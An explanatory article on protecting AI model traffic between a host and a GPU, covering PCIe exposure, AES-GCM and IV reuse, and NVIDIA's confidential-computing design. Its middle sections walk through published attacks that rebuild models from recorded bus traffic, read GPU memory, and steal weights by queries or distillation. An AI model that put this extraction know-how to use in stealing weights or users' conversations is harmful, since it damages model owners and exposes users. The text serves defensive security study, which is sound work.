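# Encrypting AI model traffic between a host and its accelerator

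## What passes between a host and an accelerator, and who could read it?

An AI accelerator is a chip that specialises in the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU), but reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) and dedicated inference chips are also used. An accelerator normally works under a host, which is the server's main processor with its own memory and software. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) distinguishes integrated GPUs, which share a die and memory with the processor, from discrete GPUs, which are separate units with their own memory. Discrete GPUs dominate AI work, and they connect to the host through a bus called PCI Express (PCIe). The model and whatever a user types into it therefore have to travel over a bus that normally carries data unencrypted.

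### One request, step by step

A language model with 70 billion weights, the numbers set during training, takes up 70 GB if each weight is stored in one byte. Before the model can answer anything, the host reads the file from disk into its own memory and copies it across the PCIe bus into the accelerator's memory. The model just fits on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022 with 80 GB of memory. The weights cross the bus once, when the server loads the model, and then stay in the accelerator's memory. Someone who wants to capture them from the bus has to be recording during loading, although whoever runs the server can restart it at any time to repeat the transfer.

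The host also sends the accelerator code in the form of kernels, which are small compiled programs that run on the accelerator. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and another might rescale a vector. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, embeds compiled kernels in the host's executable file and loads them onto the GPU at run time. Commands, which are encoded differently from kernels, make the GPU copy a block of data, launch a kernel or wait for earlier work to finish. Each command has a header, which gives its type and size, and a data field. Kernels cross when the program loads them, whereas commands keep crossing for as long as the model runs.

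When a prompt arrives, the host splits it into tokens (word fragments, each with a number) and sends the numbers to the accelerator, about 4 KB for a thousand tokens. The accelerator processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. Each further token takes another pass through the model, called a decode step, in which the host submits work and reads back a token.

A host can submit work to its accelerator tens of thousands of times a second. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) uses a synthetic decode loop with 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, plus a final one that scores the vocabulary, for about 181 kernel launches per step. On a B200 GPU without encryption, a step took roughly 2.6 milliseconds, so the host made nearly 70,000 launches a second. Software can remove most of those launches by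 recording a whole step as a "graph" and submitting it all at once, but the output token still has to return to the host after each step.

The KV cache also crosses the bus, but only sometimes. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses again when it processes later tokens. Serving software stores them in this cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. The cache is a processed form of the conversation, and it gets big. For a model with 80 layers, whose keys and values each contain 1,024 two-byte numbers, it takes about 330 KB per token, or 3.3 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Three such conversations would fill the space that the 70 GB model leaves free on an H100. When memory runs short, the software may move part of the cache to host memory and fetch it back later, which sends users' conversations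 across the bus in bulk, in both directions.

### Packets, address windows and memory

PCIe carries all this as packets. To write, the sender issues one packet with an address and the data. A read takes two packets: a request with an address and a tag, then a completion with the data and the same tag, so the two can be matched even when packets arrive out of order. In the format that Zhu and colleagues describe, a header takes 16 bytes and a payload at most 512, so loading the 70 GB model takes at least 137 million packets. The protocol's error detection guards against electrical noise but does not hide the contents.

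Either end can start a transfer. Accelerators use direct memory access (DMA) so that the host's processor doesn't spend most of its time copying data. The driver, the host software that controls the device, supplies an address and a length, and the device reads or writes host memory on its own. The host reaches the device through a set of address windows, called BARs after the base address registers that hold their positions. When host software reads an address inside a window, the bus turns the read into packets to the device. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the H100, note that without NVIDIA's confidential mode an administrator on the host can freely read and change both the GPU's control registers and its memory through these windows. The administrator can do this with ordinary software access and doesn't need a probe.

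The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) controls DMA. It sits between the devices and main memory, translates the addresses that devices use, and blocks any access for which its tables hold no entry. Each device can have its own table, and the usual unit of permission is a page of 4 KiB. How well this works depends on the software around it. For *Thunderclap*, Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues built an FPGA device that imitated a working network card, and plugged it into machines running macOS, FreeBSD and Linux with the IOMMU in use. Within seconds it could read private network traffic in the clear and take control of the operating system, because the operating systems had left sensitive data in pages that the card could reach, or had kept pages open for longer than necessary. Vendors have since shipped fixes. For AI workloads, the more basic limit is that host software fills in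 the tables, so the IOMMU gives a customer no protection from the host.

Where the data is stored also matters, because some memory is much easier to tap. Registers and caches are on the accelerator chip, and reading them with a probe means opening the chip. The H100's largest cache holds only 50 MB, less than a thousandth of the example model, so nearly all the weights sit in larger memory. In data-centre GPUs that is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor, with no exposed wires in between. Gu and colleagues class probing of HBM as a sophisticated physical attack that has a high chance of destroying the silicon, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes it. Consumer graphics cards mostly use GDDR, separate chips whose signals run along the circuit board. DDR, the ordinary memory of the host and of many FPGA cards, often comes as modules in sockets.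 Someone can pull a module out and put a recording device, called an interposer, between it and the socket.

### Who might be reading

Three parties have a stake in this traffic: the model owner, who owns the weights; the data owner, who owns the prompts and answers; and the operator, who runs the machine. One company may be all three. On a rented cloud server they can be three separate parties, and both owners then have something to hide from the operator. Zhu and colleagues consider a vendor that sells a device with its private model inside. The customer is then both operator and data owner, pays a licence fee that may reach millions of dollars a year, and has the hardware on its premises and a motive to copy the model.

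The most powerful adversary is privileged software on the host: the operating system, or the hypervisor, which is the program that runs virtual machines. It can read host memory, open the address windows and rewrite the IOMMU's tables. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao), part of the Linux kernel's documentation, assumes that the host fully controls the data moving between a virtual machine and its devices, and so can read it, change it or replay old copies. It adds that this does not mean the operator is malicious. A hypervisor is a large program with many places to attack, and an intruder who takes it over gets the same access. Servers also have a small management controller on the motherboard that technicians use to log in remotely. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes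 this controller as a route to everything in the machine.

Another tenant of the same server starts with much less access. If the operator assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine, other tenants cannot observe it directly. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, by contrast, runs several customers' programs on one GPU without fully separating their address spaces, and Wang and Oswald consider it unsuitable for tenants who do not trust each other. They also find that GPUs have historically been worse than ordinary processors at clearing memory between users, so one program could find data left by another. A tenant who breaks out of a virtual machine and into the hypervisor gains the full powers of host software.

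A person with a probe needs physical access, but once they have it, the state of the software hardly matters. Engineers routinely debug new hardware with PCIe analyzers, which sit between the host and the card, record all the traffic and decode it. Zhu and colleagues recovered complete models from traffic recorded with one. The person with the probe might be a data centre technician or, if the model is sold inside a device, the customer.

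Finally, the device itself may be counterfeit or malicious, in which case it could copy the data it receives without anyone tapping the link. Markettos and colleagues point out that a PCIe device announces its own identity, so an attacker can choose which device to imitate and which driver the host will load. They also consider genuine hardware whose firmware someone altered in the factory, in shipping or through a bad update. Encrypting the link does not help, because the host would be encrypting the data for the same device that copies it.

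Most organisations already encrypt their disks and network connections, but neither measure stops any of these four at this point in the path. Disk encryption ends when the host reads the weights file into memory, and network encryption (TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages) ends when the server receives the prompt. Gu and colleagues explain that both work because a disk or network card only has to carry data, so software can encrypt the data first and the device never needs the key. An accelerator has to compute on the data, so it needs the plaintext. Methods exist for computing on data without decrypting it, but they are much slower. The practical alternative is to encrypt on one side of the bus and decrypt on the other, inside the accelerator, which must therefore hold a key.

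### Session keys and AES-GCM

Both ends use the same key, and they create a new one for each session. On NVIDIA's GPUs, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the driver and the GPU's firmware do this through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side picks a secret number, computes a public value from it and sends that value across. Each then combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both get the same result. A listener who records both public values cannot feasibly compute that result. But an attacker who can change the traffic could sit between the two sides and run a separate exchange with each. The exchange therefore also needs proof of who is at the other end, which certificates provide.

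Once a key is in place, the traffic uses AES-GCM. AES is a cipher that scrambles one 16-byte block at a time under a key, and GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) applies it to longer messages and detects tampering. NIST, the US standards institute, specified GCM in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007). NIST is now revising that specification and asked for comments in June, before any draft existed (*Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026).

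*Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries* (Böck, Zauner and colleagues, 2016) describes the encryption steps. The sender takes a 12-byte initialization vector (IV), which is not secret but must be new for every message, and attaches a 4-byte counter. Encrypting that block with AES gives 16 bytes that look random. The sender repeats this, raising the counter by one each time, until there are enough bytes to cover the message. These bytes are called the keystream, and the sender XORs them with the plaintext to produce the ciphertext. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so applying the same keystream a second time restores the plaintext.

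On its own this would hide the data without protecting it from changes. Flip one bit of the ciphertext and the same bit of the plaintext flips, which in a weight could be the sign. GCM therefore adds a 16-byte authentication tag. The sender derives a secret value *H* by encrypting a block of zeros, treats the ciphertext blocks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ as coefficients of a polynomial, and evaluates it at *H*:

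*T* = *C*₁·*H*ⁿ⁺¹ ⊕ … ⊕ *C*ₙ·*H*² ⊕ *L*·*H* ⊕ *E*(*J*₀)

Here ⊕ is XOR, the multiplication is a special one for 16-byte blocks, *L* encodes the length, and *E*(*J*₀) is the encryption of the IV with the counter at its starting value. The receiver computes the same tag and rejects the message if the two differ. (NVIDIA's white paper calls the tag a digital signature, which is loose: anyone can check a signature with a public key, whereas checking this tag takes the secret key.)

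All of this depends on never using an IV twice under one key. Suppose a model gives one user the answer "YES" and another "NO.", and a fault makes the accelerator encrypt both with the same IV. The keystream is then the same too. In hexadecimal:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 59 45 53 ("YES") | 4E 4F 2E ("NO.") |
| Keystream | 9A 1C E7 | 9A 1C E7 |
| Ciphertext | C3 59 B4 | D4 53 C9 |

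An eavesdropper who XORs the two ciphertexts gets 17 0A 7D, which is the XOR of the two plaintexts because the keystream cancels out. If the eavesdropper is the first user, and so already knows the plaintext "YES", they can XOR its bytes, 59 45 53, with 17 0A 7D to get the other user's answer, 4E 4F 2E, without breaking AES.

Repeating an IV also breaks the tag. If two one-block messages have the same length, XORing their tags cancels *E*(*J*₀) and *L*, leaving (*C* ⊕ *C*′)·*H*² = *T* ⊕ *T*′. An attacker watching the wire can see everything in that equation except *H*, so they can solve for *H* and then compute valid tags for altered messages. In January 2016 Böck and colleagues scanned the internet and found 184 HTTPS servers that repeated IVs.

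The safe way to choose IVs is to count upwards. If 8 bytes of the IV are random instead, Böck and colleagues calculate that the chance of a repeat reaches about 40% after 2³² messages, which a link carrying 70,000 messages a second would send in 17 hours. A counter also helps detect replayed messages. On NVIDIA's GPUs, each end keeps its own count and the receiver decrypts with the next IV in its count, so if an attacker records a message and sends it again, the tag no longer matches.

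### Trusted execution environments, confidential VMs and attestation

Encryption on the bus achieves little if the operator can read the key out of host memory. The keys therefore need to be kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip that hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system. Only the program running there can read the code and data inside. Early versions such as Intel's SGX protected a single program. TEEs run at close to normal speed, which is their advantage over computing on encrypted data. But Wang and Oswald note that the user has to trust the manufacturer and that the security is hard to prove rigorously.

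A confidential VM extends the idea to a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each VM has its own temporary key, and an AES engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data as it goes to the memory chips and decrypts it as it returns. The hypervisor still creates the VM, gives it processor time and can shut it down, but it cannot read the VM's private memory. Neither can an ordinary PCIe device, even if it is the accelerator meant to run the model. The memory encryption also does not cover the bus. *PipeLLM* (2024), a paper on serving language models under these conditions, points out that the link between VM and GPU is encrypted separately, with its own keys. NVIDIA's usual arrangement moves the encrypted data through a shared region of host memory called a bounce buffer.

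Attestation lets an outsider check whether this protection is in place. The operator supplies the firmware, boot program and kernel of a confidential VM and could supply altered ones, so the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it loads. It signs a report of the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects. The accelerator produces a similar report about its own identity and firmware. A model owner can keep the 70 GB weights file encrypted and withhold the key until both reports pass, so a server that fails either check cannot decrypt the weights.

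## What can be stolen from an unencrypted link?

Someone who records the traffic on an unencrypted PCIe link while a model loads and handles one input can rebuild the model, including its weights. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with the Hermes attack, in a paper posted in 2020 and presented at USENIX Security in 2021.

In their scenario, a vendor sells a device containing its model and has secured both the host and the GPU. The host starts only approved software, encrypts its disk and may keep the model in a TEE, and no other program shares the GPU. The attacker can't run code on either the host or the GPU, but can open the case, record traffic on the bus and give the model an image to classify. The attacker knows nothing about the model in advance, but can study GPUs of the same type for as long as they like.

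Bus capture matters in a fairly narrow case, when an attacker can't access data on the host but can still read the link. A confidential VM that sent its data in plaintext to an ordinary GPU would be exposed in this way. An operator who controls the software on a host without a TEE doesn't need a probe, because they can copy the weights out of memory.

### Learning an undocumented format

A recording of the bus consists of millions of packets that mix weights, compiled kernels, inputs and housekeeping data, so it looks nothing like a model file. NVIDIA's driver and runtime were closed-source, and the company had not documented the format of its GPU commands. The type of each layer would be useful to know, but it never crosses the bus, because the host's software turns "convolution" into a particular kernel before it sends anything.

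Zhu and colleagues therefore did most of the work offline, with models whose structure they already knew. They moved data they had created to and from the GPU so that they could find it in the recorded traffic and work out which bytes around it belonged to the command. They needed only the commands that move data and those that launch a kernel.

The researchers identified layer types from the compiled code that each layer ran. Each type of layer runs its own kernels, and most AI software takes these from NVIDIA's standard library, so the same compiled code appears in many models. The researchers used NVIDIA's profiling tool, which lists kernels as they run, to match each piece of compiled code to a layer type. They also noted where each launch command holds the layer's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of a filter (the small grid of weights that a convolution slides across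 an image) and the length of its steps. These positions differ slightly between GPUs, so an attacker has to repeat part of the study for each new GPU.

### Rebuilding the victim's model

The attack itself used traffic from a model classifying a single image. The packets were out of order because a GPU sends several read requests without waiting for the responses, and PCIe allows responses to overtake one another. A response may also arrive in several pieces. But the requests are in the right order, and the pieces of each response arrive in sequence, so the recording could be sorted by matching each response to its request using the tag they share.

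The other difficulty was the volume of traffic. A small network for recognising handwritten digits produced 1,077,756 data packets on one GPU, of which only about 20,000 were useful. Most of the rest came from start-up and synchronisation. Unrelated packets also appeared in the middle of commands, sometimes in the middle of a header. A jump in the memory address was often a sign of an unrelated packet, but a large block of data could cause the same jump if it was scattered over several stretches of physical memory. As a rule of thumb, if a packet continuing from the old address appeared soon after the jump, Zhu and colleagues discarded the packets in between.

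Once they had clean commands, they used the memory addresses to recover the architecture. Every kernel reads its input from one GPU memory address and writes its output to another. If one kernel writes to the address the next one reads from, the first layer feeds the second. Linking all the launches this way gives a graph of the network, and the offline tables supply the layer types and hyperparameters.

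The weights cross the bus as plain numbers, but the commands that carry them also carry inputs and much else, and the GPU often copies weights to a new address before using them. Zhu and colleagues therefore traced the weights back from the kernel launch to the copy, and from the copy to the original transfer. The software reused addresses in the larger models, so they also had to track which data each address held at the time. The command header left out the size of very large blocks, so they calculated it from the architecture. For example, a convolution with 3×3 filters, 64 inputs and 128 outputs has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights and 128 biases.

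They tested three image classifiers on three consumer GPUs, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti:

| Model | Weights and biases | Accuracy, original and all copies | Minutes to rebuild: GT 730 | GTX 1080 Ti | RTX 2080 Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6 | 9 | 10 |

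The times cover processing after the recording and depend mainly on the number of packets. For the MNIST network, the newest GPU generated nearly three times as many packets as the oldest, and rebuilding the model took 11 minutes instead of 5.

Zhu and colleagues ran each copy on 10,000 test images, and all nine had exactly the same accuracy as their originals. This is strong evidence that the copies were correct, but the test did not compare individual weights, and a few wrong ones might leave the accuracy unchanged. The architectures differed in two harmless ways. The copies lacked dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training and do nothing afterwards, and they listed some activation functions as separate layers. The copies also lacked training settings such as the learning rate, which are not needed to run a model.

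### Weights from the bus, behaviour from queries

A thief without physical access can still send a model questions and learn from the answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) starts its history of such attacks with 2016 work that extracted linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with high fidelity. Attacks on large models have extracted much less.

No one has recovered the exact weights of a production language model beyond roughly the last layer. This layer turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so the scores can vary in only *h* independent directions, and enough of them reveal both *h* and the layer's matrix. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this matrix from two small OpenAI models for under $20, and found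 that *h* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They estimated that recovering it from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000.

Even this matrix is ambiguous, because an attacker can mix the *h* internal numbers differently, adjust the matrix to compensate, and get the same scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows the possibilities to rotations and reflections, and can then detect a bottleneck in the model's internal representation one layer deeper. A recording of the bus has no such ambiguity, because the host sends the actual numbers.

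The more common method is distillation, which means training another model on the answers. The new model copies the original's behaviour but has its own weights. Distillation also takes many queries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A provider can look for and block such traffic. By October, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggested that new measures had cut the harvested data by 90 to 99%. Those measures would not stop an attacker who records traffic on the bus, because that attacker needs only one ordinary query. Bus encryption, in turn, does not hinder distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes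 a campaign whose operators extracted the models' hidden reasoning through manipulated conversations, without breaking any encryption.

Other physical attacks recover weights too, but far more slowly. *BarraCUDA* (2023) measures the electromagnetic emissions of small NVIDIA GPUs and extracts one 8-bit weight in about five minutes. At that rate, one after another, the 70 billion weights of the earlier example would take about 665,000 years. (An attacker can also infer parts of a model's structure from the pattern of memory accesses, without reading any data.)

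### A window of seconds

On a current server, those 70 billion weights cross the bus in about 1.1 seconds. That is 70 GB divided by 64 GB/s, the speed that *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives for a PCIe 5.0 link between host and GPU.

Real servers usually take longer. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) measured a peak of only 6 GB/s while loading a model over a link that could carry 32 GB/s. At that rate, the example model would take about 12 seconds. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 16 seconds on a single PCIe 5.0 link at full speed, but it doesn't fit on one GPU. Spread over sixteen GPUs, it could load in about a second, and the attacker would have to record all sixteen links at once.

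A window this short offers little protection, because a restart opens it again. Storing the traffic is the harder problem. Zhu and colleagues' recorder held 4 GB in each direction, which a PCIe 5.0 link at full speed would fill in a sixteenth of a second, with less than 6% of the example model captured. It was too small even for a 500 MB version of VGG16, because the traffic contained so much besides weights. The team pointed to a 64 GB recorder, which would still be too small for the 70 GB example model, and proposed capturing a model in parts over several runs.

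Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, a method that changes only a small subset of the weights. *Kraken* (2026) points out that to steal such a model, an attacker has to extract only that subset.

Prompts and answers cross the link for as long as the model is in use. They cross as token numbers, which anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into text. The KV cache also exposes conversations whenever it leaves the GPU. For a 65,000-token document and the model Llama 3.1 405B, *Understanding Bottlenecks* gives a cache size of 33 GB, which takes about half a second to transfer. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) notes that production systems almost always move and store the cache in plaintext.

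### Has anyone repeated it?

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have repeated Hermes with a physical tap on a current data-centre GPU, or with any kind of tap on a large language model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) still cites the original experiment as its example of theft over unencrypted PCIe. The largest model in the Hermes experiment had 15 million parameters, so the 70-billion-weight example is more than 4,000 times as large.

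The closest replication is an emulation by Jain and colleagues, who lacked the hardware to record a bus. They logged transfers in software on a server with L40S GPUs, generated the packets that a tap would have captured, and rebuilt a small image classifier from them without loss. This supports the reconstruction step on a newer GPU, but it doesn't show whether anyone can record a fast link completely.

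They also tested an attack that uses the PCIe link to read the GPU's memory instead of waiting for the weights to cross the link. With a modified driver, reading 48 GB took about 45 seconds. The memory pages came out jumbled, so they tried different arrangements until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a Llama model. They had given the attacker a lot of help by providing the model's architecture and a correct input-output pair.

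Other recent attacks steal weights without tapping the bus. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues built a malicious circuit into a wireless device with an AI accelerator. The circuit leaked the weights of four models through the device's radio transmissions. *GPUBreach* (2026) reads language-model weights from the memory of a GPU that the attacker and victim share, and uses them to identify which public model the victim started from.

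The lack of a repeat of Hermes is weak evidence of safety. Hermes depended on plaintext packets and recognisable commands, and a newer GPU without encryption still sends plaintext packets. Higher speeds make recording harder, but researchers have tapped fast modern buses. The TEE.fail attack, which SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security* page covers, used an interposer on DDR5 host memory. No one has yet demonstrated the complete attack on a model of commercial size.

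### Why scrambling the traffic is not enough

Zhu and colleagues considered several defences short of encryption. Sending decoy commands from another process would fail, because each process has its own channel to the GPU and an attacker can tell the channels apart. Changing the command headers from time to time would make the format harder to learn. Moving some layers to the host would hide them from an attacker watching the bus, but the model would run much more slowly.

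CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, shuffles a model's layers by loading them in random order at random addresses. In their emulation, this cut the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than guessing between two classes. But their version of the attack relied on layers arriving in order. The original attack followed addresses from one kernel launch to the next, and shuffling leaves those links in place. Jain and colleagues reply that modern serving software records its launches in advance as a graph, so no layer-by-layer trace appears while the model runs. The graph must still reach the GPU, though, and on an unencrypted link it does so in plaintext. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make the attack harder, not to ensure secrecy.

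Encryption removes the plaintext from the link. Zhu and colleagues listed it first among the defences but objected that, while a host can easily encrypt, the GPUs then on sale had no hardware to decrypt what it sent. NVIDIA added confidential computing with the H100.

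## How do GPUs encrypt this traffic with bounce buffers?

The H100, an NVIDIA GPU from the Hopper generation, has AES hardware in the engines that move data in and out of its memory, so it can decrypt what a confidential VM sends and encrypt what it sends back. The GPU cannot read or write the VM's private memory, so the two must exchange the ciphertext somewhere else.

### Why the GPU cannot reach the VM's memory

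Besides its encrypted private pages, a confidential VM has shared pages, which the processor leaves unencrypted. The hypervisor and devices can read these like any other memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that TDX and SEV-SNP let a device access a page only if the IOMMU's tables allow it and the VM has marked the page as shared. A hypervisor therefore cannot give a device access to private pages, even if it sets the IOMMU's tables to allow all access. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud separates the two kinds of page at a single address, with private pages below it and shared pages above.

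Disks and network cards have the same problem, and Linux solves it with a general-purpose bounce buffer. The kernel copies outgoing data, which other software has already encrypted, from private pages to shared ones, where the device can fetch it. NVIDIA's driver manages its own bounce buffers and encrypts the data it puts in them. Asad and Grunseid confirmed that these are separate from the kernel's buffer on a B200, a GPU from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. When they traced the kernel's buffer, they saw disk and network traffic but none from the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still relied on bounce buffers with release 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

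### A copy to the GPU and back

All the NVIDIA software that handles plaintext on the host runs inside the confidential VM. A kernel-mode driver controls the GPU. A second kernel driver, for unified virtual memory (UVM), moves pages between host and GPU as programs need them. Each application also loads a library called the CUDA user-mode driver.

Suppose an application copies the 70 GB model from the earlier example to the GPU. The weights are already in private memory, where the VM's own software can read them normally. The copy then goes piece by piece:

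1. The driver encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM, using a key that it shares with the GPU, and gets ciphertext and a 16-byte tag.
2. It writes both to the bounce buffer in shared memory.
3. A copy engine, which is the GPU's DMA hardware, reads them across the PCIe bus.
4. The copy engine decrypts the piece, checks the tag and stores the plaintext in the protected region, the part of GPU memory closed to the host. If the tag is wrong, the transfer fails.

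To send an output token back, the copy engine encrypts it as it leaves the protected region and writes the ciphertext and tag to the bounce buffer. The driver then decrypts it into private memory. The host can change shared memory at any moment, including between a check and the use of the data, so the order in which the driver copies and checks the data matters. For status messages from the GPU, Gu and colleagues observed that the driver copies the ciphertext into private memory before checking the tag.

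Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls while a B200 sent 8.25 GiB of data back to the host. Each call handled about 517 KB, which matched the size of the bounce buffer. With pieces of that size, loading the example model would take about 135,000 rounds of encrypting, copying and decrypting. The host does its share in software on about one processor core per GPU, which slows large transfers.

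Someone reading the host's shared memory gets the same ciphertext as someone with a probe on the bus, because the bus adds no encryption in this setup. The data in each packet is encrypted, but the packet headers, including addresses and lengths, are readable.

Most CUDA programs run unchanged in this mode, but some features rely on a device reading the program's memory directly. One is pinned memory, which is host memory kept at a fixed physical address so that the GPU can fetch from it at any time. In confidential mode, UVM has to manage this memory instead, moving it through the bounce buffer in encrypted pages. In its 580 driver release notes, NVIDIA (2025) also rules out GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data with GPU memory without going through host memory.

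### The engines inside the GPU

The hardware design grew out of copy protection for films. NVIDIA's GPUs could already keep decoded video in a closed area of memory and stop most of the GPU's engines from copying it elsewhere. For the A100, the generation before the H100, NVIDIA adapted this into Ampere Protected Memory, which Azure offered as a limited preview in 2022. That feature kept data confidential, and the H100 added confidentiality for code and protection against tampering for both.

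NVIDIA publishes overviews of the system but few specifications. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out many of the missing details by studying an H100. They added logging to the two open-source kernel drivers and loaded a modified encryption library to watch the closed-source CUDA software from outside. This let them observe the keys and messages on the host's side directly, but they had to infer what happens inside the chip. They also compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents.

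Four kinds of engine do the security work:

| Engine | Main role | AES-GCM or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts the boot chain and checks the GSP's firmware | Not part of the data path |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and ends the SPDM session with the driver | Encrypts and decrypts |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands and wipes memory | Decrypts only |
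| Copy engines | Move data in and out of the protected region | Encrypt and decrypt |

The operator turns confidential mode on by changing a setting in a small permanent memory on the card and resetting the GPU. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the firmware then wipes the GPU's memory and old secrets, sets up the firewall that closes off the protected region, and only then enables the PCIe link. Because the operator controls the setting, the customer has to check the GPU's attestation report to confirm that confidential mode is on.

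The FSP runs first. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks the FSP's firmware. The driver supplies the GSP's firmware as two images, which it puts in ordinary shared memory. It then sends the FSP the address, hashes and signatures of the smaller image. The FSP copies that image into the GPU and checks NVIDIA's signature before running it. The smaller image then loads and checks the main firmware. The host can read the images while they are in shared memory, but if it alters them, the signature check fails.

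The driver opens an SPDM session with the GSP after the small image starts running and before the main firmware starts. SPDM is the standard protocol a device uses to prove its identity and agree on keys. The GPU allows only one session start-up per boot, so NVIDIA keeps the driver loaded even when no program is using the GPU. Unloading the driver would destroy the keys, and a new session would require a reset that wipes the GPU.

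How the FSP and SEC2 divide their work is less certain. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA said in its 2023 talk that the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces attestation reports, but assigned those jobs to SEC2 in its patents. They suspect that the work moved from one engine to the other as the design changed. Which engine does the work makes no difference to a customer's security, since both are inside the trusted boundary.

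### Forty-four keys from one secret

The SPDM session gives the driver and the GPU a shared master secret. Both sides derive further keys from it, each for a single purpose. On the H100, Gu and colleagues counted 44:

| Engine | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands and replies | 2, one per direction |
| GSP | Memory transfers between driver and GSP | 2, one per direction |
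| GSP | Reports of memory faults, sent to the driver | 2, one per type of fault |
| SEC2 | Command channels for applications | 2, one to encrypt and one to sign |
| SEC2 | Command channels for the kernel drivers | 2, one to encrypt and one to sign |
| SEC2 | Commands that wipe memory | 2, one to encrypt and one to sign |
| Copy engines | Copies for applications | 16, for 8 engines in 2 directions |
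| Copy engines | Copies for the kernel drivers | 16, for 8 engines in 2 directions |
| **Total** | | **44** |

The eight copy engines in the table are logical engines, which are visible to software and pass work to physical engines. "Signing" here means computing an HMAC, a tag made from a message and a secret key. Like the tag in AES-GCM, an HMAC exposes any change to the message, but it does not hide the contents by itself.

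Using a separate key for each direction prevents two problems. Both ends count their messages, so with one key for both directions, the host's fifth message and the GPU's fifth message could use the same IV and therefore the same keystream. Anyone who recorded both could then XOR them, as in the "YES" and "NO." example. An attacker might also send a message back to its sender, which would accept the tag as valid if it used the same key for sending and receiving.

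Using different keys for each privilege level separates applications from the kernel drivers, which use the copy engines for jobs such as updating the GPU's page tables. These tables determine the memory each program can reach. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA library fetch only the application keys from the kernel-mode driver, so an intruder who takes over an application and reads its keys should be unable to forge the drivers' commands. But all channels on the same copy engine and at the same privilege level share keys, so the keys do not separate two applications in one VM. The VM's operating system and the GPU's memory management still have to keep them apart.

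SEC2 cannot encrypt, so it has no keys for sending data. Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA left encryption out of this engine. SEC2 reports completed work through unprotected counters in shared memory. Earlier drivers signed memory-wiping commands with SEC2's general kernel key. Newer drivers have two keys for wiping, but the drivers that Gu and colleagues examined never used the key meant for encryption.

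### Counting messages to stop replay

A channel is a queue of work for one engine. Each channel on a copy engine keeps two counts, one for messages to the GPU and one for messages from it. Both ends raise the matching count after each message, and the count determines the initialization vector (IV).

If the host records message 41 on a channel and later puts it back in the bounce buffer, the tag doesn't match because the GPU is already using the IV for message 42. If the host instead withholds message 41 and delivers 42 in its place, the tag doesn't match because the GPU is still using the IV for 41. The host can still stop the session at any time, but it could also do that by cutting the power, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

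Channels that share a key must never share an IV, so their counts cannot simply all start from zero. The usual solution is to use some of the IV's 96 bits for a channel number and the rest for the count. This split would also explain why NVIDIA (2024) warns, in the first general release notes for the H100's confidential mode, that a copy engine can run out of IVs, at which point transfers fail and the application crashes. At 70,000 messages a second, a 96-bit count would last about 36 quadrillion years and a 32-bit count less than a day, so the warning makes sense only if the count is much shorter than 96 bits. A crash is still better than restarting the count, which would reuse IVs and expose data.

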